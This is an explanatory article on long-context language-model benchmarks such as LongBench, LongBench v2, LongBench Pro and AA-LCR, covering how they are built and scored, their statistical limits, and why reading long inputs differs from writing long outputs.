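# What long-context benchmarks such as LongBench measure, and what they say about long-form writing

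## Long inputs, long outputs and what a benchmark score stands for

A large language model takes in text and writes a continuation, such as an answer to a question, a summary or a requested story. Developers have raised the amount of text a model can take in from a few thousand words to the length of several novels. Researchers use long-context benchmarks to test how well models use the extra room, by scoring their short answers about long texts. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest and best known, has 4,750 test items in English and Chinese.

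Other benchmarks test long outputs. The model gets a request, writes several thousand words in reply, and a program, a person or another model grades the result. This task is usually called long-form generation. It has something in common with the long-input task, but much less than the shared word "long" suggests, so a good score on the first kind of test may not mean that a model will also write well at length.

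### Tokens, windows and output caps

Models process text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and the token count for the same text can vary by model and language. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. At three quarters of a word per token, a 10,000-word story takes roughly 13,000 tokens.

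The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write: the user's request, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the developer's instructions. The output is what the model then writes. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both prompt and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, "including the response itself". Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before the final answer, also use part of the window for that working. OpenAI's *conversation state* likewise counts input, output and reasoning tokens.

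The shared limit exists because a model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier output. By the middle of a long story, the first half is part of the model's input.

Most providers also cap output separately, well below the window. The current Claude models can write up to 128,000 tokens per request inside a window of a million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000, which together equal the window. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists limits of a million tokens in and 64,000 out for that model. Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon is an exception. It can write up to 1,048,576 tokens, as 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, although prompt, working and output share a single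 window of about that size.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Most output per request (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 128,000 | 16,384 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,000,000 | 64,000 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 1,000,000 | 1,048,576, less prompt and working | 杨 |

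A long prompt can leave less room in the context window than the output cap allows. If a user gives a Claude model a prompt of 950,000 tokens and requests the full 128,000 tokens of output, only 50,000 tokens of the window remain. Anthropic's API accepts the request anyway, and the model stops mid-text when the window is full. Reasoning also counts toward the output cap, so a model that reasons for 100,000 tokens has at most 28,000 left for the text itself.

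An output cap only sets the maximum length a model can write, so a model with a cap of 128,000 tokens may still not write even 10,000 words when asked.

### A question about a long text, and a request for one

Bai and colleagues define their task as producing an answer A from an input I and a context C. In a question-answering item, I is the question, C is the document and A is the answer. I and A tend to be short, while C is thousands of tokens long. For example, one of LongBench's 21 datasets pairs questions with stories and film scripts that average 18,409 words.

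In the same notation, a request for a 10,000-word story has an I of a line or two, giving a premise, the length and perhaps a narrator. C is empty, and A is 10,000 words long. Nearly all the work is now in writing A rather than reading C, so the grading has to change too. Bai and colleagues can score most answers by how many words they share with a reference answer, but no reference answer exists for a story that nobody has written yet.

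Reading and writing long texts also make different demands on memory, though the two tasks are more alike in this respect. A model writing a long story must stay consistent with what it has already written, so a character who died at word 2,000 should still be dead at word 9,000. Keeping track of this closely resembles reading, which is the main reason to hope that reading ability carries over to writing. But the model made up the text as it went along, so it had to decide what would matter later, and it has no question at the end to help it find the relevant passage.

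Almost all benchmarks have either long inputs or long outputs, not both. In their paper on *LongWeave*, a generation benchmark from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the typical input and output lengths of ten benchmarks. They counted every text with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

| Benchmark | Typical input (tokens) | Typical output (tokens) |
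|---|---|---|
| LongBench | 16,000 | 100 |
| RULER | 128,000 | 100 |
| HELMET | 128,000 | 100 |
| InfiniteBench | no fixed limit | 100 |
| LongWriter-Bench | 100 | 5,000 |
| LongGenBench (Liu and colleagues) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| LongGenBench (Wu and colleagues) | 100 | 8,000 |
| HelloBench | 300 | 8,000 |
| LongProc | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| LongWeave | up to 64,000 | up to 8,000 |

These figures are approximate and hide some variety, since LongBench includes summaries as well as one-phrase answers. The first four benchmarks require about 100 tokens of output, or 75 words, and the other six require 40 to 80 times as much. In LongBench the model reads about 160 tokens for each one it writes, while in LongWriter-Bench it writes about 50 for each one it reads. Of the ten, only LongProc and LongWeave have both long inputs and long outputs. Two separate teams each named a benchmark LongGenBench, and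 the two are often confused.

Even in the generation benchmarks, the longest typical output in the table is around 8,000 tokens. The 10,000-word story is longer, at 13,000 tokens, and a novel that filled a 128,000-token cap would be 16 times as long as that longest typical output.

### Why input got most of the attention

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, argued that the field had neglected long outputs. They counted 104 papers on long-context tasks at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences in 2024, of which 102 dealt with long input and two with long output. Yushi Bai is also the first author of *LongBench*, so the criticism comes partly from within long-input research.

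The sorting is rough. Their appendix counts *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* as an input paper, along with several papers on long videos and one on microscope slides. Its conference lists contain 99 titles, not 102, and one of the 99 is also counted under output. Reclassifying a handful of papers would change the ratio but not remove the imbalance.

Wu and colleagues' second piece of evidence, about what users want, is weaker. They sorted 100,000 real user requests by length, in bands of 2,000 to 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, 8,000 to 16,000, and above. They counted the words in each prompt, but used Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B to predict how long a reply each request called for. In every band except the highest, requests that called for a long output outnumbered requests with an equally long input by more than two to one. The ratio was nearly 15 to one in the 4,000-to-8,000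 band. In a second sample, from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations called WildChat, the ratio peaked at nearly 20 to one in the same band.

Two things push these ratios up. WildChat users could not upload files, so long inputs are rarer there than in ordinary use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The predictions of output length also look too high. Wu and colleagues gave the predicting model a worked example that asks for the key differences between classical and quantum computing, and labeled it as needing 2,000 to 4,000 words. Many people who ask that question would be satisfied with 300. The figures support the claim that many users ask for things a long document could satisfy, but they are a much weaker measure of how many users want one.

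Wu and colleagues point to training data as one reason researchers stay away from long output even though people want it. In two common datasets for teaching models to handle long text, inputs average 5,945 and 12,134 words, while outputs average 218 and 169. Cost is another reason. A model can process many prompt tokens in parallel but has to produce output one token at a time, which is slower and more expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens on GPT-6 Astra and $50 per million output tokens.

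Wu and colleagues also present objections to their own position. One is that nobody needs a single long output, because a model can write a long text in short steps and read the result of each step before taking the next. If that works well, reading becomes the bottleneck and the 102 papers focused on the right problem. Another is that long outputs will stay incoherent until models understand long inputs properly, so work on input has to come first. Both objections assume that long writing mostly requires reading, and that assumption can be tested.

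### From a score to an ability

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of items, graded in a fixed way. Readers treat it as a measure of a broader ability, perhaps without noticing, and LongBench's early results show how this can mislead them. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, the strongest of the eight models in the first round, scored 44.7 overall. That average included 71.0 on matching a summary to the English passage it came from and 4.5 on counting how many different passages a long text contained, so a reader who took 44.7 to mean "moderately good with long texts" would have been wrong about both tasks.

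Someone who uses the benchmark to choose a model for writing novels is hoping that an ability it tests will carry over to one it doesn't. This is called transfer, meaning that doing well on one test goes with, or causes, doing well on a different task. A correlation is much easier to check than a cause, by giving the same models both tests and seeing whether they rank in the same order.

Rank correlation puts a number on that. The commonest version is Spearman's rho. Rank the n models on each test, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. If no two models tie, then

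ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A rho of 1 means the two tests put the models in the same order, −1 means exactly the reverse order, and 0 means that one order tells you nothing about the other. Only the ranks enter the formula, so it does not matter that one test runs from 0 to 100 and the other from 1 to 10. Here are five invented models, with invented scores:

| Model | Reading score (of 100) | Reading rank | Writing score (of 10) | Writing rank | d² |
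|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 1 | 6.1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 66 | 2 | 7.0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 58 | 3 | 3.9 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 49 | 4 | 5.2 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 4.8 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.6. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and 21 of those give a ρ of 0.6 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree at least this well about one time in six. With twenty-odd models, a ρ that high would almost never occur by chance.

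A high rho can be misleading, because large, recent models beat small, old ones at nearly everything. A sample that mixes the two will show a strong rank correlation between almost any pair of tests, even when the tests have nothing particular in common. A high rho is also not much help in choosing between two good models. In the invented example, the best reader, A, writes worse than B, and C, which ranks third at reading, writes worst of all. Even a rho of 1 could not show that training a model to read better would make it write better. Testing that requires training a model on reading and then measuring whether its writing improves.

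## How LongBench, LongBench v2 and LongBench Pro are built and scored

LongBench was released in 2023, LongBench v2 in 2024 and LongBench Pro in January 2026. They use different questions and scoring methods, so scores on one are not comparable with scores on another. The later two were built partly because their makers were unhappy with earlier tests.

### The 21 datasets of the original LongBench

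Bai and colleagues took six datasets directly from earlier research, adapted ten more and created five themselves. They put every item into the same format, so one program can run and grade them all.

| Task type | Datasets | Items | What the model does | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 4 | 750 | answers a question about a story, paper or report | F1 |
| Questions across documents | 4 | 800 | combines facts from several articles | F1, and ROUGE-L for one dataset |
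| Summarization | 4 | 800 | summarizes reports, meetings or news | ROUGE-L |
| Few-shot learning | 4 | 800 | follows a pattern set by worked examples | accuracy, F1 or ROUGE-L |
| Synthetic tasks | 3 | 600 | counts passages, or matches a summary to its passage | exact match |
| Code completion | 2 | 1,000 | writes the next line of a program | edit similarity |

Some of the length in LongBench is padding. For three of the multi-document datasets, LongBench combines Wikipedia articles that contain the answer with others that don't, up to a maximum length, and shuffles them. In one few-shot dataset, the context is a list of 100 to 600 labeled questions, and the model has to label one more. The texts are also short by current standards. English items average 6,711 words, or about 9,000 tokens, which is roughly 1% of a million-token window.

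Exact match gives credit only when the answer is identical to the reference, which suits a task whose answer is a number. Edit similarity, used for code, gives a higher score when fewer characters need to change to turn the model's line into the real one. Both measures leave little room for dispute. Some datasets use plain classification accuracy, and the other 14 use F1 or ROUGE-L, which cause most of the scoring problems.

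The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category averages, so writing one line of code counts for as much as all the summarization tasks combined. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's category scores in 2023 were 45.1, 36.2, 23.9, 57.6, 51.0 and 54.1, which average to its reported 44.7.

### Counting shared words

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the model's answer. Then

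F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The usual scoring program ignores capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the question is why the captain in a sea story turned back, and the reference answer is "a broken rudder", which counts as two words. A model answers, "The captain turned back because the ship had a broken rudder." Eight of those words count and two match the reference, so precision is 2/8, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.4.

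If another model answers "a broken mast", which is wrong, one of its two words matches, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5, higher than the right answer's score. A model that answers "the steering failed", which is nearly right, gets zero. Bai and colleagues knew about the problem and, for the questions they wrote themselves, told their annotators to choose ones with definite answers where possible. That helps more with questions about names and dates than with questions about why somebody did something.

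ROUGE-L also takes word order into account by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words, the model's summary has m and the reference has n, then precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and the combined score simplifies to 2L / (m + n).

Take a one-sentence reference summary: "The agency missed its deadline because it lacked trained inspectors." It has ten words. Here are three invented summaries to compare with it:

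| Model's summary | Accurate? | m | L | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because it lacked trained inspectors, the agency missed its deadline. | yes | 10 | 5 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Too few qualified staff meant the work finished late. | yes | 9 | 1 | 2/19 = 0.11 |
| The agency met its deadline because it hired trained inspectors. | no | 10 | 8 | 16/20 = 0.80 |

The first summary uses exactly the reference's words but loses half the marks because two clauses are swapped. The second is a fair paraphrase but gets credit only for the word "the". The third gets the facts backward and scores highest. Real summaries are longer, so these chance effects average out a little, but a model that writes well still loses points for using its own words.

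ROUGE-L scores differed little between models in the 2023 results. On a dataset of US government reports averaging 8,734 words, Llama2-7B-chat-4k scored 27.3, although its window of about 4,000 tokens held only around a third of an average report. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, with its longer window, scored only 29.5. Either the rest of each report matters little to a summary, or ROUGE-L barely reflects whether a model has read it.

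Engineers still use the original LongBench for the narrower job of checking that a change to a model has done no harm. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a paper on saving memory by discarding part of what a model stores about its input, uses the 16 English datasets with their original metrics. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the A.X K2 model before and after a change that let it consult only 2,048 positions in the text at a time. Its LongBench score was 62.80 before the change and 62.99 after. Scoring by word overlap is less of a problem here, because both versions probably phrase their answers in much the same way.

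### How a question got into LongBench v2

In *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) dropped word-overlap metrics such as F1 and ROUGE, which they called unreliable. They also argued that models could answer many questions in earlier benchmarks by finding the right passage, without understanding much else. Each of the 503 questions in v2 has four options and one correct answer, so a program can score a response by checking a letter. The texts run from about 8,000 words to 2 million, with a median of 54,000.

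The questions fall into six categories:

- 175 on a single document
- 125 on several documents
- 81 on learning something new from the text, such as how to translate a language from its vocabulary book
- 50 on the code of a software project
- 39 on long conversation histories
- 33 on tables and other structured data

Only a small share of the questions are about fiction: 30 general questions about novels, 22 about the killer or the motive in a detective novel, and 20 that involve putting a novel's minor events in order.

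To build LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues hired 97 annotators who held or were studying for a degree at a top university. Annotators uploaded documents they had personally read or used. A program rejected texts under 8,192 words and texts that overlapped heavily with earlier ones. For each accepted document, the annotator wrote a question, four options, the correct answer and the evidence for it.

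Annotators had to avoid simple retrieval questions, which the team considered too easy for current models. They also had to avoid trick questions and questions that required counting large numbers of things or a lot of outside expertise. Because v2 leaves out such counting, a good score is no evidence that a model can do it, and counting was the original benchmark's hardest task for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k.

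Next, three models answered the question: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash. If all three got it right, the annotator had to rewrite it. Questions that passed went to one of 24 reviewers, whom the team had chosen from the annotators by subject and year of study. The reviewer checked the question against the rules, downloaded the documents and tried to answer, using search tools if useful. If the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back as too easy. After 15 minutes, the reviewer could reply "I don't know". After answering, the reviewer saw the official answer and the evidence, and judged whether the answer was objective and fully correct.

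Reviewers sent back 15% of submissions: 7% for being too easy, 4% for breaking the rules and 4% for having a wrong answer. The team dropped a question after more than five revisions. Annotators earned 100 yuan for each accepted question, plus up to 50 for a long text and 50 for a hard question. The whole set cost 100,000 yuan and took more than two months.

This screening lowered the scores of the models and reviewers used for it. GPT-4o-mini scored 29.3% on the finished benchmark, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Much of that low score reflects the model's weakness, but the screening also excluded every question that GPT-4o-mini and both GLM models had all answered correctly. It lowered the reviewers' scores too, by excluding every question they solved in under three minutes.

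Whether v2's ban on simple retrieval worked is open to dispute. *LEAPS* (2026), a paper that introduces a rival test, classes v2 among benchmarks that by design measure only recall. Bai and colleagues had earlier cut each text into chunks of 512 tokens and given models only the chunks most similar to the question. GPT-4o did best with 128,000 tokens of chunks and still scored 0.6 points lower than on the ordinary text, so they concluded that retrieval alone could not solve the questions. But Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, scored 4.1 points higher on 32,000 tokens of selected chunks than on the full 128,000. Since discarding most of the text helped, the evidence for many answers is probably in a few passages. The model must still work out what those passages imply, and with scores below 50% it often failed to, so saying that v2 measures only recall goes too far.

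LongBench v2 reports a manual check of 70 questions, of which 68 were fully correct, for an estimated error rate of about 3%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 10%. The paper also tests models on the questions without the texts. GPT-4o scored 33.1% that way, against 50.1% with the texts. Without the texts, it scored 40.0% on questions about single documents, probably because it had seen some of the documents in training.

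### What people scored, and why "Easy" means 100%

The reviewers' answers are also the source of the human baseline of 53.7%, which measures how well people can answer by searching a document under time pressure. Reading the median text once at 250 words a minute would take more than three and a half hours, and the reviewers had 15 minutes. On 50 questions about sets of academic papers and textbooks they scored 22%, which is worse than guessing, though "I don't know" counted as a miss. It is unknown how a model that beats the baseline would compare with someone who had read the whole text.

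The official *LongBench v2* website divides the questions into 192 Easy and 311 Hard ones. According to a footnote on its leaderboard, Easy contains only questions that the reviewers answered correctly within ten minutes, so the human score on Easy is 100% by definition. The reviewers' 25.1% on Hard also results from this sorting, because Hard contains the questions they took longer than ten minutes to solve or didn't solve.

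The paper gives a slightly different rule, under which a question is Hard if the reviewer could not solve it within ten minutes and at least two of the three screening models also failed, and Easy otherwise. A question that the models solved but the reviewer could not would then count as Easy, so people could score below 100% on Easy questions. The published human score of 100% fits the footnote's rule better. Under either rule, only the overall human score of 53.7% is useful for comparison with models.

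Surprisingly, some models on the leaderboard scored higher on the longest texts than on mid-length ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, scored 67.2% on texts under 32,000 words, 56.3% on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 words, and 71.0% on longer texts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.3% on the longest texts and 54.4% on the middle group, even though its 128,000-token window was too small to hold any of the longest texts in full. The grading program cuts out the middle of a text that does not fit.

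These results don't rule out that length hurts the models, because the length groups contain different kinds of question. Reviewers scored 22% on questions about several academic documents, where the texts have a median length of 27,000 words. They scored 75% on translation from a vocabulary book, where the median is 132,000 words. A group of longer texts can therefore contain easier questions, which can offset or outweigh any effect of length. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) points out that length and difficulty can't be varied separately in v2 because it uses real documents. Bai and colleagues recommend comparing two models on the same length group rather than one model across groups.

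### How far 503 questions can separate two models

A score on v2 would come out a little differently if the annotators had happened to write another 503 questions of the same kind. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.63 and n = 503, the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 503) = 0.0215, or about 2.2 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 4.2 points either way. So a model that scores 63% might score between about 59% and 67% on the whole population of such questions. Bai and colleagues list the benchmark's small size as a limitation.

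Comparing two models is somewhat more precise than that margin suggests, because both answer the same questions. Only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between them. Suppose one model scores 64.6% and another 62.2%, a gap of 12 questions, and there are 100 questions that only one of them gets right. If the models were equally good, chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 questions but rarely one larger than 20, so a gap of 12 is weak evidence that the first model is better.

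Scores on the subsets are much less precise. The subset with the longest texts has 108 questions, which gives a margin of error of around 9 points either way. The structured data subset has 33, so each question is worth 3 points.

Blind guessing scores 25% on average, so a model's score is higher than the share of answers it knows. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, it will score k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 63% therefore corresponds to knowing about 51% of the answers. GPT-4o's 50.1%, the best result in 2024 for a model that answered directly, corresponds to about a third. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview held the record at the time with 57.7%, and it was the only one of that year's 17 models to beat the human score of 53.7%.

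### LongBench Pro

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *LongBench Pro* to include more questions and more kinds of task, and to study the effect of length fairly. It has five items for each combination of 25 subtasks, two languages (English and Chinese) and six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, or 1,500 in total. Because every length has the same mix of tasks, a model's scores at different lengths are comparable, unlike in v2. Most models did worse on longer texts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only slightly, from 74.50 at 8,000 tokens to 71.77 at 256,000.

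Chen and colleagues found that the time people need to write good questions about a text rises steeply with its length, so they had models write the drafts. For each document, five leading models of 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3) proposed three candidate questions, with answers, a rationale and a worked solution. Human annotators checked the answers and chose the best candidate, using the five models' own responses to estimate difficulty. A question counted as challenging if at least one model got it wrong. Two more annotators then reviewed each item independently. In a later audit of 300 items, 97.3% had fully correct answers.

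The five models that wrote the drafts also took the test, and they finished among the top six of the 46 models:

| Model | Overall score | Wrote drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.42 | yes |
| GPT-5 | 72.61 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.87 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.82 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.41 | no |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66.97 | yes |

The simplest explanation is that the team picked the strongest models to write the questions. A model may also have an advantage on questions it wrote or whose answers it first proposed. Human checking reduces that advantage, as does choosing questions that at least one of the five models got wrong. The published scores aren't enough to determine how much of the advantage remains.

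Chen and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty according to which models failed on them, which creates the same circularity as the human score on v2's Easy questions. A question is "Extreme" if at most one of the same five models can answer it correctly, so those five do badly on Extreme questions by definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.77 on them, including credit for partly right answers. Given three tries at each question, it produced a completely correct answer at least once on only 10.68% of them.

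Each kind of task has its own score. Multiple-choice questions count as right or wrong. Where the answer is a list of things in the text, F1 returns, but it now compares whole list entries instead of words, so the sea-captain problem goes away. For summaries, Chen and colleagues wrote a formula with two halves:

score = 0.5 × (highest SemSim) + 0.5 × (highest ROUGE-L)

SemSim is an automatic estimate, from 0 to 1, of how close two texts are in meaning. The program compares the model's summary with three reference summaries and keeps the best value of each measure. A good paraphrase now gets credit for its meaning, and three references give it more chances to share a wording, but half the score is still word overlap. With a hypothetical SemSim of 0.9, the paraphrase about "too few qualified staff" would score 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.50. Chen and colleagues counted a summary as correct only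 above 0.65 when they graded difficulty. Even a summary with a SemSim of 1 needs a ROUGE-L above 0.3 to pass that threshold, which is higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored on any of the four summarization datasets in 2023.

Fourteen of the 25 subtasks need "full" context, where the model must combine evidence from distant parts of the text. The other 11 need only "partial" context, where the evidence lies in one area. For example, listing all the places where a document contradicts itself needs full context, while checking whether one specific rule is broken needs only partial context. Models scored between 7.32 and 10.84 points lower on the full-context tasks. Some of the drop may come from the grading, because paired tasks can use different measures. In the grouping tasks, for example, the full-context version requires the exact proportions of every category, while the partial-context version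 gives partial credit for a list of examples. But every model that Chen and colleagues compared in this way did worse on full context, which is hard to explain by grading alone.

Broken down by task, the average scores of the mainstream models spread widely:

| Kind of task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Finding passages; putting events in order | above 80 |
| Matching sentences to their sources | 63 |
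| Calculation, comparing versions, working out rules | around 60 |
| Grouping and counting | 58 |
| Answering questions; summarizing | below 55 |
| Spotting contradictions and violations; tracking a long dialogue | below 49 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to writing a long story, where the writer has to notice that a character's eyes have changed color or that a promise from chapter two is still unfulfilled. But one of its three checking subtasks is finding spelling errors, so missed contradictions are not the only cause of a low average. The model is also reading someone else's text, with a question that tells it to look for problems, so its score may not match how consistently it writes.

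### AA-LCR, and how much room is left

Model comparisons often include a fourth benchmark beside the LongBench family, AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning). Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models independently, built it around the kind of reading that office workers do. Each of its 100 questions is about a set of reports, legal papers or similar documents totaling about 100,000 tokens. Answers are written rather than multiple-choice, and a language model checks whether they agree with the official ones. Students wrote the questions and kept only those that three weaker models got wrong. Human testers got 40 to 60% right on the first try. At launch in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 led with 69%.

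In September 2026 the company released version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it corrected 16 of the 100 official answers, clarified the instructions and replaced the grading model, so the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. That 16% correction rate is much higher than the 3% error rate that Bai and colleagues estimated for v2 from their 70 questions. Under the old answer key, a model that answered every question correctly might have lost up to 16 points.

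The most recent leading scores on the three current benchmarks look like this:

| Benchmark | Questions | Top score (%) | Model | 95% margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, all questions | 503 | 64.6 | Qwen3.5-397B | ±4.2 | SK Telecom, August 2026 |
| LongBench Pro | 1,500 | 73.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ±2.2 at most | Chen and colleagues, January 2026 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | 100 | 88.7 | Kimi K3 | ±6.2 | Artificial Analysis, late 2026 |

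AA-LCR has the least room left for higher scores. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, Step 5 Preview is second with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 86.3%, a gap of less than three questions. Some of the rise since 2025 must come from corrected answers, but probably not most of it. When SK Telecom ran the previous version in 2026, the earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 69.7%. Even if all 16 corrections had gone in its favor, they would not cover the 19-point gap to Step 5 Preview.

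LongBench v2 leaves more room for improvement, though how much is less certain. Qwen3.5 scored 64.6%, 1.3 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tops the official leaderboard at 63.3%. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model would score about 97%, around 32 points above Qwen3.5. But SK Telecom compared only models with published weights, and the strongest models are not among them. The nearest thing to a recent score for one of OpenAI's stronger models comes from *LongHarness Bench* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62% on 50 of the v2 questions when it read the text directly. It scored between 60% and 68% when it used software to handle the text in pieces, depending on the software. With 50 questions, the margin of error is 13 points either way, which is too wide to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better or worse than Qwen3.5.

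SK Telecom also found a defect. Bai and colleagues state that all the v2 test data are in English, but 87 of the 503 questions contain Chinese or Japanese characters. Removing them changes the order of the four models that the company tested:

| Model | All 503 questions (%) | 416 questions without such characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.8 | 63.2 |
| A.X K2 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
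| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 61.4 | 61.3 |

SK Telecom's A.X K2 is the only model to gain from the filtering, rising from third to second. The company put the filtered results in its main text but, to its credit, also published the full set. All four models are within 3.2 points of each other in both versions, which suggests that the benchmark cannot rank them.

The best LongBench Pro score comes from a test of 2025 models, and later models would presumably do better. That score is 27 points below full marks, but models can't gain all of those points, because summaries make up 8% of the items and even an excellent summary in fresh words scores well below full marks. If the best achievable summary score were 0.7, that alone would lower the highest achievable total by 2.4 points.

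Newer scores are scarce partly because many developers no longer publish them. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) audited the reported results for four flagship models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. None of the four developers included any of the audit's seven long-context benchmarks in its main results table. DeepSeek did report a score of 51.5% on LongBench v2, but only for the base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. All four reported results on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. In an October 2026 revision of its headline Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis dropped AA-LCR and added two tests in which models carry out long tasks with tools.

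## Retrieval, aggregation and reasoning over a long text

LongBench scores are averages over tasks that require quite different abilities. Researchers commonly sort such tasks by three of these, retrieval, aggregation and reasoning, and a single document is enough to show how they differ.

In a retrieval task, a model has to find the relevant part of a long text and can ignore the rest. For example, a lawyer at a public inquiry into a factory fire might give a model 600 emails, about 100,000 tokens in all, and ask when the fire inspector first visited. If one email gives the date, the model only has to find that email.

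The lawyer then asks how many safety complaints the staff made before the fire. Each complaint is easy to recognize, but the model has to go through all 600 emails and count the complaints correctly. This is aggregation, which means combining information scattered across a text.

Finally, the lawyer asks whether the plant manager knew the alarm was broken when she signed the safety certificate. No single email contains the answer, but one gives the date she signed. In others, an electrician tells the shift supervisor about the alarm, the supervisor tells the deputy manager, and the deputy briefs the manager the day before she signs. This requires multi-step reasoning, because the model can't tell which email matters next until it has understood the one before.

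The questions about complaints and about the manager also require finding information in the text, so a wrong answer doesn't show which ability failed. Test designers therefore prefer artificial texts that isolate one ability as far as possible.

### Finding one passage

The developer Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence stating a fact, such as the code to somebody's locker, into a long stretch of irrelevant text, often essays by the investor Paul Graham. The tester then asks the model for the code and checks the answer. Repeating this with the sentence at different depths and with texts of different lengths gives a grid of scores, which shows where in a text the model starts to miss things.

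By 2024 the needle-in-a-haystack test no longer separated most models. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of seven kinds of long-input task, compared seven models on the test at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and five of them found every needle. One of the five, the small Llama-3.1-8B, scored 2.9 out of 100 at the longest length when it had to answer questions and cite the source of each sentence, while GPT-4o scored 44.3. Gemini 1.5 Pro found only 36% of the needles at 128,000 tokens but was better than the other six models at ranking passages by relevance.

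A needle is easy to find partly because it has nothing to do with the text around it, as *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out. For example, a sentence about a locker code stands out in an essay about start-ups. RULER, a 2024 suite of 13 artificial tasks, makes the needle harder to find in some of its eight needle tests, for instance by surrounding it with similar needles that give wrong answers. Its other tasks include tracking the values of variables and finding the most frequent words.

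MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) hides the target among near-copies. The input is a long conversation in which a user asks a model for many short pieces of writing. In the version with eight needles, the user might ask for a poem about rain eight times, and the model under test must then reproduce one of those poems, say the third. A search for "poem about rain" turns up all eight, so the model also has to know their order. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University, gives credit on this task only for an exact match.

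In all these tests, the question usually shares words with the passage that answers it. NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes that help. In an example given in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The two share no telling word, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to connect them. Some questions add another step, for instance by asking who has been to Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden.

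Small models do badly on this. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B got 36.7% right with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000. Qwen2-7B, the previous version, had found every ordinary needle up to 128,000 tokens in the tests by Yen and colleagues. Not knowing where the opera house is may lower a small model's score, but it would do so at every length, so it can't explain why the score halves as the text grows. Much of the success on ordinary needles evidently came from matching words.

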